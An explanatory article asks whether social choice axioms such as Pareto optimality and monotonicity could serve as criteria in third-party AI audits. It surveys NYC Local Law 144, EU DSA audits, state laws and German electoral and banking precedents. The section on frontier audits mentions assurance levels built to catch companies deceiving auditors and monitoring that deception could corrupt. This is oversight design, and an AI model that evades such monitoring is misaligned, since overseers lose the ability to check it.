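# Can Normative Axioms Serve as Requirements in Third-Party AI Audits?

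## What is a normative axiom, and what does an audit need from a requirement?

In a third-party AI audit, a body independent of the provider (the company or agency whose system it is) examines an AI system against stated criteria. Social choice theory, a branch of economics and mathematics, studies how many people's preferences can be combined into one decision, as in an election. Since the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in the early 1950s, researchers in that field have written precise statements, called axioms, of how a fair procedure ought to behave. AI systems now combine many people's preferences too, for instance when a developer trains a chatbot on thousands of judgments about which of two answers is better. An auditor might therefore check such a system against the axioms, though this is mostly a proposal so far.

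### Profiles, rules and axioms

Suppose a housing charity has three drafts, A, B and C, of its advice chatbot's standard reply to a tenant facing eviction. Three tenants rank the drafts.

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | A | B | C |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

This table is a profile, which is the full list of preferences everyone involved has stated in one case. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any profile into one collective outcome or ranking. Each of the three people can rank the three drafts in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles here, and a rule must produce a result for each one.

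Draft A wins if we count first places. But suppose the charity dislikes extremes and adopts a "compromise rule", under which the draft that most people put in the middle wins. B has two middle places and A has one, so B wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* says it is easy to find cases like this, where two methods pick different winners from the same input. Something seems wrong with B's win, though, and social choice theorists have a name for each problem with it.

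The compromise rule does pass two axioms, anonymity and neutrality, because it only counts how often each draft is ranked in the middle. *Anonymity* means that the outcome depends on which rankings are submitted, not on who submits them. *Neutrality* means that swapping the drafts' labels in every ranking also swaps them in the outcome.

*Pareto optimality* means that if everyone prefers A to B, the collective result must not put B above A. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer A to B and the rule picks B, that single outcome breaks the axiom.

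*Condorcet consistency* requires that an option win if it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. A beats B by three votes to none and C by two to one, so the compromise rule fails this axiom too. In 12 of the 216 profiles, no option beats both of the others, so the axiom imposes no requirement.

*Monotonicity* appears in a Dartmouth list of properties that a voting system should have. It means that a winner should still win if some voters move it up their rankings and nothing else changes. A rule that elects the option with the most middle places violates this. Suppose B is winning and Ana moves it to the top of her ranking, ahead of A. B now has one middle place and A has two, so A wins even though B gained support.

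*Participation* means that nobody should get a worse result by voting honestly than by staying at home. If Ana stays at home, A and B tie with one middle place each. She would rather have that tie than the certain B she gets by voting. Showing this takes two runs of the rule, one with Ana and one without, whereas a single run was enough for Pareto optimality. (The smallest number of cases that always suffices to exhibit a violation is an axiom's dimensionality.)

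*What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) defines an axiom as a property that people have argued for on normative grounds and stated with mathematical precision. Formal fairness definitions, such as equal rates of favourable decisions for two groups, also fit this description.

The word can mislead anyone who remembers it from geometry. For a mathematical logician an axiom is something obviously true, while for a social choice theorist, as Endriss and Schmidtlein explain, it is something obviously desirable. A rule can perfectly well break it, and most conceivable rules do. With three voters and two options there are eight profiles, and each can have three outcomes (either option, or a tie). That makes 3⁸ = 6,561 conceivable rules, of which only 3⁴ = 81 satisfy neutrality. Even this mild-looking demand excludes almost 99% of them. (The paper prints 93.75% for this case, which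 is the right figure for rules that never return a tie.)

Even "obviously desirable" slightly overstates the case for these axioms. Endriss and Schmidtlein stress that nobody has to accept any of them in all circumstances, and that mathematics cannot settle which ones are reasonable. Anonymity, for example, gives a tenant with a court date next week no more weight than someone who is merely curious about housing law. One can argue for or against that, so an auditor who tests for anonymity is taking a side.

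### What an audit consists of

The most exact account of auditing comes from accountants. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for the profession worldwide, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on nearly everything except historical financial statements. A newer standard, ISSA 5000, replaces it for sustainability reports covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). ISAE 3000 still applies to other non-financial subjects, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no project to revise it.

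An audit in this sense has a criterion, evidence, a conclusion and a level of assurance. The criterion is the benchmark for judging the subject. Evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach a conclusion, and it must be sufficient in both quantity and quality. The auditor presents the conclusion in a written report for people other than the auditee. For the charity's chatbot, the criterion might be Pareto optimality and the evidence a log of profiles and outcomes.

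The level of assurance describes how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor has accepted. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, for example, that the system satisfies Pareto optimality under the stated conditions. For *limited* assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material problem, for example, that 500 test profiles gave no reason to suspect a breach. According to the IAASB, neither level is absolute, partly because auditors test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

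Who conducts the audit also matters. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, somebody with an interest in the relationship does the checking, typically a customer checking a supplier. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both does it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), all affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI, instead divide audits into internal, collaborative and external. In their collaborative audits, an outside team works without safeguards against conflicts of interest, so it is not independent even though it comes from outside the organisation. They count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee or, where the auditee pays the fee, if rigorous safeguards apply. They do not count it as an audit when journalists or activists probe a system without formal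 access, even if they find many flaws.

Then there is access to the system. With black-box access the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal activity. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, place "gray-box" access in between, with partial views such as samples of internal logs. They also propose four assurance levels for audits of the most capable AI systems, and access deepens with each level:

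- Level 1 (limited assurance) takes weeks to a few months and relies mainly on black-box queries, plus a small amount of non-public information.
- Level 2 takes months, with gray-box access and staff interviews. They equate it with the accountants' reasonable assurance.
- Level 3 means white-box access over several years.
- Level 4 is continuous verification, meant to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

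When they wrote in January 2026, only level 1 was immediately achievable, and levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Their sample conclusion for level 1 is only that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

The voting axioms suit the lower levels in one respect, because each is a property of a function from profiles to outcomes, regardless of how the system computes those outcomes. An auditor who can submit profiles and observe the outcomes has, in principle, the right kind of evidence.

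### Would an axiom qualify as a criterion?

Under ISAE 3000 an auditor has to determine, before accepting the work, whether the criteria are suitable. The standard names five characteristics.

| Characteristic | What IAASB asks of a criterion |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance | The resulting information assists the intended users' decisions |
| Completeness | The resulting information omits no relevant factor that could reasonably affect those decisions |
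| Reliability | Different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances |
| Neutrality | The resulting information is free from bias, as appropriate in the circumstances |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the resulting information |

A vague description of expectations, such as a promise that a chatbot will "respect its users", is not a suitable criterion. Settling for limited assurance does not change this, because a criterion that is unsuitable at one level of assurance is also unsuitable at the other.

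Axioms look strongest on reliability. Two auditors given the tenants' table and the outcome B will both report a breach of Pareto optimality. Lam and colleagues want a criterion to let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence, and this comes close. However, versions of the axiom differ on ties. If A and B had tied for first place, the result would breach Endriss and Schmidtlein's version, which bars B from the set of winners, and the Dartmouth version, which requires A to rank above B. A looser version, which requires only that the result not put B above A, would allow the tie. An auditor can remove the ambiguity by choosing one version and publishing it.

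The harder problem is obtaining the profile that every one of these axioms takes as given, since a deployed chatbot does not come with one. Somebody has to decide whose preferences count (for example, those of tenants, landlords or the charity's lawyers) and how to collect them. Two careful auditors could decide differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same system. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, offers a test for laws that also suits axioms. If two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under the law, the law is probably too vague to serve as a criterion by itself. By that test, a bare axiom seems too vague as well, even though it is stated mathematically. This is a familiar problem, and it can be remedied. ICAEW says much the same of the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, which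 needs converting into control objectives specific to the organisation before anyone can give assurance on it.

The axioms do fairly well on understandability, since most people can follow "everyone preferred A and the system chose B". But their names can mislead. A report that a chatbot "satisfies neutrality" means that the procedure treats the options alike. Many readers would take it to mean that the chatbot is politically even-handed, and an accountant might think it describes the criterion.

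The wording of Pareto optimality favours no group, but its neutrality in the accountants' sense is still doubtful because the choice of axioms can introduce bias. The compromise rule satisfies the axioms of anonymity and neutrality on all 216 profiles. A charity that picked those two axioms for its audit would get a clean report on a rule that overrides a unanimous preference. That makes it easy to engage in audit-washing (using a weak or ill-defined audit to claim compliance or safety that it does not establish). IAASB tells auditors to consider who selected the criteria, and regards an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select them.

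No single axiom is close to complete. All three tenants might prefer a reply that gets the law wrong, and a system that chose it would pass the Pareto test. ISAE 3000 allows an audit to cover only one aspect of a subject, though the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. An axiom-based audit would probably have to be limited in this way.

An axiom's relevance depends on the case, and an auditor may not notice when it is missing. Pareto optimality only requires something when everyone agrees about a pair of options. If twenty people each chose between A and B by tossing a coin, they would all agree about once in 524,000 tries. Real preferences are less random, but an auditor who tests a system on artificial profiles of this sort could report no violations without having tested a single case where the axiom applies. The charity's trustees would learn almost nothing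 from that result.

The source of a criterion also matters. Under ISAE 3000, a criterion is presumed suitable, absent signs to the contrary, if law prescribes it, or if a recognised expert body issued it through a transparent process and it meets the users' needs. The voting axioms come mostly from scholarly journals and books, which the standard allows as sources but without that presumption. An auditor who wants to use an axiom therefore has to argue for its suitability in each engagement.

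## What do third-party AI audits check today, and against what?

Auditors could skip that argument if a law or a recognised standard already contained an axiom. None of the main AI audit regimes contains one. New York City's comes closest, because its auditors have to calculate how far a hiring tool is from treating groups equally. Elsewhere, auditors mostly check whether a company does what a law or its own policy requires, and the company has often written the benchmark.

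### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer in the city may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The city's final rule took effect in July 2023.

The audit has to cover at least sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

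impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's candidates whom the tool moves forward. For tools that score candidates instead, the auditor uses the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

Suppose a tool screens 450 applicants for a warehouse job.

| | Screened | Invited to interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
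| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |
| Men | 250 | 100 | 40% | 0.40 ÷ 0.40 = 1.00 |

The demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, is 10 percentage points here. A disparity can look large by the ratio but small by the gap. If the tool invited only 3% of the women and 4% of the men, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be 1 percentage point.

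An impact ratio of 1 for every group would mean equal selection rates, and a demand for equal rates is an axiom in the broad sense. New York's auditors measure how far a tool is from satisfying that axiom, but Local Law 144 does not require tools to satisfy it or even to reach a minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and the warehouse tool, at 0.75, falls below that line. Its employer can publish the ratio, keep using the tool and still comply with the city's law, whatever other anti-discrimination law may require. Studies of compliance suggest that many employers publish nothing.

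Even a ratio this simple leaves a lot to decide. Lam and colleagues try to settle those decisions with what they call a criterion audit, in which an independent auditor checks a system against a public list of verifiable conditions, all of which must hold. They turned Local Law 144 into fourteen such criteria, plus more detailed sub-criteria.

Eight of the fourteen concern the calculation. The company has to define the tool, describe the dataset, say which demographic categories the data can support and define what counts as a positive outcome. It also has to define its metric, identify the favoured and disfavoured groups, and disclose the impact ratios. If it uses selection rates, its calculations of statistical significance must meet the federal guidelines.

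These definitions can change the result. Suppose the employer goes on to hire six of the women and seven of the men. Women now have the higher hiring rate, 3% compared with 2.8%, and the men's impact ratio is below 1, at about 0.93. Lam and colleagues give the choice between interview rates and hiring rates as an example of something the company should justify and a competent auditor should assess.

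Sample size matters too. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. With 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men invited, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance roughly half the time.

The other six criteria go beyond the law's minimum. Three require the company to make some person or body accountable for the risk of bias, define that party's duties and show that it carries them out. The last three concern a risk assessment. Lam and colleagues added these because they think a purely mathematical test misses much of what makes a tool discriminatory. For example, a tool might spread candidates over several pages, and recruiters might mostly contact those on the first page. A risk assessment should identify this, and the auditor should then check whether the selection rate accounts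 for it.

In this version of the audit, the company does the testing. The auditor reviews its documents, verifies the evidence (for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation) and publishes a finding on each criterion. This improves on reporting a ratio alone because it reveals the choices behind the number. However, none of the fourteen criteria sets a minimum acceptable result, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.2 could satisfy the disclosure requirement just as well as one with 0.95. A pass means that the company measured bias competently and has somebody in charge of it.

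### The EU's platform audits and the AI Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. It covers the recommender systems that choose what people see, though it is not specifically an AI law. The European Commission has also designated the chatbot ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the extra duties that come with this designation apply from the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

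Auditors must give a separate conclusion on each obligation. Google's (2025) compliance report for Google Play defines the obligations at the level of sub-articles, so the list is long. Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative.

An auditor can check some obligations almost as written. For example, a very large platform must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user, and an auditor can check whether that version exists. Other obligations need interpretation. Platforms open to minors must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Two careful auditors could easily disagree about what "high" means, which is the sort of vagueness ICAEW's test is meant to identify.

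The platform's management fills that gap. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* explains that the audit criteria rest on the internal benchmarks management uses to judge its own compliance. Deloitte's *Rules for external audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* says the draft rules envisaged that an auditor might apply different criteria from the platform's and mark the conclusion "positive with comments". The final version removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria, in line with recommendations from many platforms and audit firms. Auditors can still comment on a benchmark they find weak.

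That arrangement fits poorly with the accountants' advice to consider who selected the criteria. It may also help explain why auditors were timid in the first round, in 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found most of those reports, mostly written by the Big Four accounting firms, "not very ambitious". The auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in any depth, especially those from recommender systems. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined reports on nineteen platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified compliance with transparency duties.

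In the 2025 round, 19 of the 23 services covered received negative opinions, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). Only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. These results are less harsh than they sound, because a single failed sub-article has the same effect on the overall opinion as twenty. Little can be inferred from them about how demanding the benchmarks were.

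The 2026 reports are now coming out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers those published by 1 December. One case shows that an auditor can refuse to accept a platform's account of what the law requires. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

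Scott and Jahangir also found that most companies now compare their child-protection processes with guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, which they had not done a year earlier. This suggests that a vague duty can acquire an outside benchmark once a public body writes one down. An axiom could enter DSA audits in the same way, or a platform could adopt one voluntarily, for instance to govern how it combines users' ratings. An auditor could not insist on an axiom merely because they thought it was a good idea.

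The EU's AI Act also requires outside assessment, but only for some systems. Providers of most "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools, may assess their own compliance, so a tool that needs an independent audit in New York may not need one in the EU. Assessment by an outside "notified body" is required mainly for AI in products that already need such approval, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. The duties for hiring tools and similar uses were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 calls for independent external evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models, with exceptions.

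### A proposal for the most capable models

In a January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues concluded that proper auditing of the companies developing the most capable AI models did not yet exist, although these companies had let outsiders test their models for years. Most evaluators had only black-box access and focused on what the models could do. Few examined how the companies managed risk.

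Brundage and colleagues propose two tasks for auditors. The first is to verify the company's claims. If a developer says that a filter blocks requests for help with nerve agents, the auditor checks whether the filter exists and how well it works. The second is to compare the company's systems and practices with its own safety and security policies, with regulation and with industry best practice. For example, the auditor might find a public version of the model without the filter, although the developer's policy promises it on every public version.

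The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The available criteria cover these risks unevenly. Brundage and colleagues find that company policies only partly address the social effects, and that the frontier AI laws of California and New York omit them. An auditor using only those two laws would have no criteria for assessing a company's record on emotional dependence.

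They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can still mislead. A developer may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a much riskier internal model. A finding about an axiom could mislead in the same way, since a finished chatbot might not satisfy Pareto optimality even if an auditor established that one of its components did.

Their four assurance levels, which they call AI Assurance Levels, are easiest to tell apart by what each would miss.

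| Level | Would probably catch | Would miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to elicit; anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
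| 3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Deliberate deception, down to fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor runs private tests, reads what the company supplies, and mostly trusts the company about the rest. Brundage and colleagues say one of the first audits of this kind was a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an independent evaluator. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one the public uses. Level 3 adds continuous automated monitoring and the authority to examine any system or decision. Level 4 would involve several independent teams, unannounced inspections and hardware checks, modeled on arms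 control verification.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They said levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments started soon. They call their cost figures very uncertain.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria, roughly the freedom that the final DSA rules took away. An auditor could then choose an axiom as a criterion, or use one to make a company's claim precise. For example, if a developer said that its chatbot's rules reflected the views of the public, an auditor could check whether the procedure for choosing those rules ever picked one when everyone consulted preferred another. Axioms are less likely to enter audits as best practice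 for now, because the industry has no settled practice of testing for them.

### State laws and the White House accord

Three US states passed measures on AI auditing in 2026, which Transparency Coalition summarised in October in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that offered input on some of the bills.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on access and on publishing the results. It also requires each developer to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Illinois auditors will therefore probably spend much of their time checking whether a company follows its own framework, although the law specifies which subjects the framework must cover.

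California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for AI auditors, and California's AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing auditors and recommend a bill. California's working groups seem to offer the best opportunity in these laws to introduce a formal criterion, because they have yet to write their standards.

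At the federal level, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord states that each company should have four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

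The September text contained no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December after a meeting with the six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. On 6 December, Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

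The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is an odd order. An accountant following ISAE 3000 might have to turn the work down for now, since the criteria may not be finished. The companies could ask their new auditors to help draft the standards, but then the auditors would be assessing controls against their own work. "Monitoring model safety" is also a much looser task than giving an opinion on whether specified controls work. An audit under the accord could be rigorous, but nothing published so far guarantees it.

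On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which it presents as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but says the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

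More auditors will not by themselves settle what to measure. Building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to remains "notoriously difficult", according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit. Axioms would help with part of this problem because they define exactly what would count as a failure. The published criteria of these regimes currently contain no axiom from social choice theory.

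| Audit regime | Criterion | Who wrote it | Numerical or procedural | Social choice axiom? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, with no minimum | The city | Numerical | No, though a ratio of 1 for every group amounts to equal selection rates |
| Criterion audit for Local Law 144 | Fourteen criteria on the calculation, governance and risk assessment | Lam and colleagues | Mostly procedural | No |
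| EU Digital Services Act | Each obligation in the Act, judged by internal benchmarks | EU legislators; platform management for the benchmarks | Mostly procedural | None in the Act |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Legal requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight | EU legislators, with detail from standards bodies | Mostly procedural | None in the Act |
| Proposed frontier AI audits (Brundage and colleagues) | The company's claims and policies, regulation and best practice | Companies, legislators and industry bodies; auditors could add their own | Both | No |
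| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's duties under the law, probably including its own risk framework | State legislators and the developer | Probably procedural | None reported |
| White House accord | Whether the company's internal controls work | The signatories, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Procedural so far | None announced |

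## Has an axiom become an enforceable rule in other fields?

Authorities in other fields have sometimes turned an axiom into a rule. In 2008 Germany's constitutional court struck down part of an electoral law because a party could lose seats by gaining votes. Bank regulators later replaced a risk measure that violates an axiom with one that satisfies it. The German case is the clearer example because the violation itself made the provision unlawful.

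### Votes that cost seats

German voters have two votes. One chooses a local member in one of 299 constituencies. The other, here called the party vote, goes to a party's list in the voter's state. Lübbert (2009), in *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts*, a briefing by the German parliament's research service, explains how the old law turned these votes into 598 regular seats:

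1. Party votes across the whole country determined how many seats each party got.
2. Each party's seats went to its state lists in proportion to their party votes.
3. Any constituencies the party had won in a state counted towards that state's share, and candidates from the list filled the rest.
4. A party that had won more constituencies in a state than its share there kept the surplus. These "overhang seats" made the parliament larger.

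In a state where a party had overhang seats, a larger share of seats gained it nothing, because its local winners already held more seats than that share. But the extra seat in that share had to come from the party's list in another state, where it might have added a member of parliament. Winning more votes could therefore leave the party with fewer seats.

This became visible in 2005, when a candidate in Dresden, in the state of Saxony, died eleven days before the federal election. The constituency voted two weeks after the other 298, when everybody already knew the results elsewhere. According to *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht als Gesetzgeber anstelle des Gesetzgebers* (Haug, 2012), the centre-right CDU would lose a seat if it got 41,226 or more party votes in Dresden.

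| | At least 41,226 CDU party votes in Dresden | Fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDU's share of seats in Saxony | 11 | 10 |
| Constituencies the CDU won in Saxony | 14 | 14 |
| CDU members from Saxony | 14 | 14 |
| CDU members from Saarland | 2 | 3 |
| Total for the two states | 16 | 17 |

The figure of 14 constituencies comes from Wahlrecht.de's *Beispiele für negatives Stimmgewicht nach dem neuen Wahlgesetz* (2011). Haug gives 13, apparently leaving out Dresden itself. Sources also disagree about where the extra seat would have come from. Pehle (2008), in *Die Bundestagswahlen von 2005 und 2009*, cites the judgment and says North Rhine-Westphalia rather than Saarland. The CDU loses one seat overall either way.

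CDU supporters worked this out too. Der Spiegel's *Der Charme des Partykillers* (2008) reports that people encouraged them to give their party votes to a different party. The CDU's total in the constituency fell from 49,638 in 2002 to 38,208, and the CDU got the extra seat.

Dresden was unusual only because people could see the effect coming. Anyone with the published totals can find it after an ordinary election, as Behnke (2010), in *Negatives Stimmgewicht, Erfolgswert und Überhangmandate*, did for 2009. By then the law handed out a party's seats one at a time, each to the state list with the highest value of

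party votes ÷ (2 × seats the list already has + 1).

The CDU was entitled to 173 seats nationally. For the last one, these two states had the highest values:

- Schleswig-Holstein: 518,457 ÷ (2 × 7 + 1) = 34,563.8
- Lower Saxony: 1,471,530 ÷ (2 × 21 + 1) = 34,221.6

Schleswig-Holstein received the seat but sent no additional member because it had overhang seats. If the CDU had won 5,133 fewer votes there, Schleswig-Holstein's figure would have dropped just below Lower Saxony's, and the CDU would have had one more member of parliament. The party's national entitlement would have stayed at 173 seats, since it could lose up to 64,733 votes before that changed.

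Behnke calls this a breach of monotonicity, which for elections like these means that more votes must never bring fewer seats. But he dislikes the popular name for it, "negative vote weight", because nobody can point to the 5,133 voters whose votes were negative, and because the votes in Schleswig-Holstein took a seat from the list in Lower Saxony, not from their own list. If we treat the two lists as rivals, it is normal for one to lose when the other gains votes. So the old rule fails the axiom when we count seats by national party, but arguably passes when we count them by state list. National parties seem the better unit, because majorities in parliament depend on them, but the axiom alone does not determine which to use.

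### What the court required

The court considered how votes affect parties. Its press release of 3 July 2008 on the ruling does not use the word "monotonicity". The judges derived the requirement from the constitutional principles that elections must be equal and direct. A vote must be able to help the party it is cast for, and voters must be able to tell whether it will. The court accepted that some votes have no effect, such as those for the losing side under majority voting, but it did not allow a vote to harm the party it was cast for.

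The problem also arose in Hamburg, where about 19,500 fewer votes for the centre-left SPD could have given that party another seat. The court found that the effect generally influenced the result whenever overhang seats arose. According to Haug, the court was willing to overlook such paradoxes if they happened only in rare and unavoidable cases, but it did not say how rare they had to be.

An earlier correct calculation had not been enough to get this result. Pehle recounts that in 1994 the law professor Hans Meyer published a calculation showing that the CDU would have won two more seats in that year's election with 4,000 fewer votes in Thuringia and 41,000 fewer in Saxony. Meyer presented this to the same court in a case about overhang seats, but the judges split 4–4 in 1997 and neither group addressed the problem. In 2008 he returned to the court to support a complaint by Wilko Zicht,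 a mobile phone technician whose hobby was electoral law.

The court let the 2005 result stand and gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to change the law, so the 2009 election still used the unconstitutional rule. The governing parties' bill, which the Deutscher Bundestag (2011) published two days before the deadline, ended the pooling of a party's state lists. The new law, passed that September, allocated seats first to the states, based on how many people voted in each, and then to the parties within each state.

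This did not work. Wahlrecht.de recalculated the Dresden vote and found that the CDU would still have gained a seat overall if 5,000 of its voters had stayed at home. Saxony would have had 33 seats instead of 34, and the CDU's share there would have been 10 instead of 11, but the party would have kept its 14 constituencies. This violates the participation axiom, because the voters would have done better by not voting.

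In July 2012 the court struck down the 2011 law as well. Haug accepts its logic but thinks the court was too quick to assume, with little support, that the effect was about as likely as before. For the effect to occur under that law, a state had to lose a seat without hurting the party, and the seat then had to go to the same party in another state. A numerical limit on the probability would have made the disagreement easier to settle.

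The Deutscher Bundestag's *Negatives Stimmgewicht* (2012), another research briefing, describes a fairly simple remedy. Parliament could fix each state's number of seats in advance, based on its population or its number of eligible voters, so that turnout would not affect it. A 2013 law based the number on population.

### Two loans and a measure of risk

Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and regulators need a measure of risk to decide how much. For years the standard measure was *value-at-risk*. At the 99% level, this is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 1% chance of exceeding.

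Suppose a bank makes two loans of €100 million each. Each borrower has a 0.8% chance of defaulting, independently of the other, and a default wipes out the whole loan. The chance of a loss on either loan alone is below 1%, so each loan's 99% value-at-risk is zero. The chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.59%, which is above 1%, so the 99% value-at-risk of the two loans together is €100 million.

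This breaks *subadditivity*, the requirement that the measured risk of two combined portfolios not exceed the sum of their separate measured risks. The result is strange because spreading money over independent borrowers normally reduces risk. A bank can also easily look safer by putting the loans in separate portfolios and reporting zero for each.

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. With one loan, the borrower defaults in 0.8 percentage points of that 1% and the bank loses nothing in the other 0.2, so the average loss is €80 million. With two loans, there is a 0.0064% chance that both default and the bank loses €200 million. In the rest of the worst 1%, it loses €100 million.

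| € million | One loan | Sum of the two | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-at-risk at 99% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 80 | 160 | 100.64 |

Expected shortfall always satisfies subadditivity. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now uses expected shortfall, with a cutoff at the worst 2.5% of cases, to calculate capital requirements for market risk. The approach is part of the international standards that national regulators turn into rules for their banks.

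The axiom alone may not have brought this about. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) points out that expected shortfall also depends on the size of losses beyond the cutoff, while value-at-risk does not. A regulator could prefer it for that reason without considering subadditivity. Supervisors also don't have to test a bank's portfolios for subadditivity, because the prescribed measure guarantees it.

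### Why value-at-risk stayed in the backtests

The new measure is harder to check with a backtest, which compares a bank's past forecasts with what happened. For value-at-risk at 99%, a supervisor can count the days on which losses exceeded the forecast. A sound model should produce about 2.5 such days in 250 trading days, and ten would suggest the model is unsound.

That count does not measure how large the losses were. If two banks' losses exceed their forecasts on three days, they get the same result even if one exceeds its forecast by €1 million each day and the other by €500 million. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) noted that the Basel backtests would still largely rely on counting at the 99% level, both for individual trading desks and for the whole trading book. The backtests would mostly use a different measure from the one that determines banks' capital.

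Much of the argument about this concerns *elicitability*. A quantity is elicitable if some formula for penalizing forecasts against outcomes gives a forecaster the lowest expected penalty for reporting the true value. The mean is elicitable because squared error is such a formula, and value-at-risk is elicitable too.

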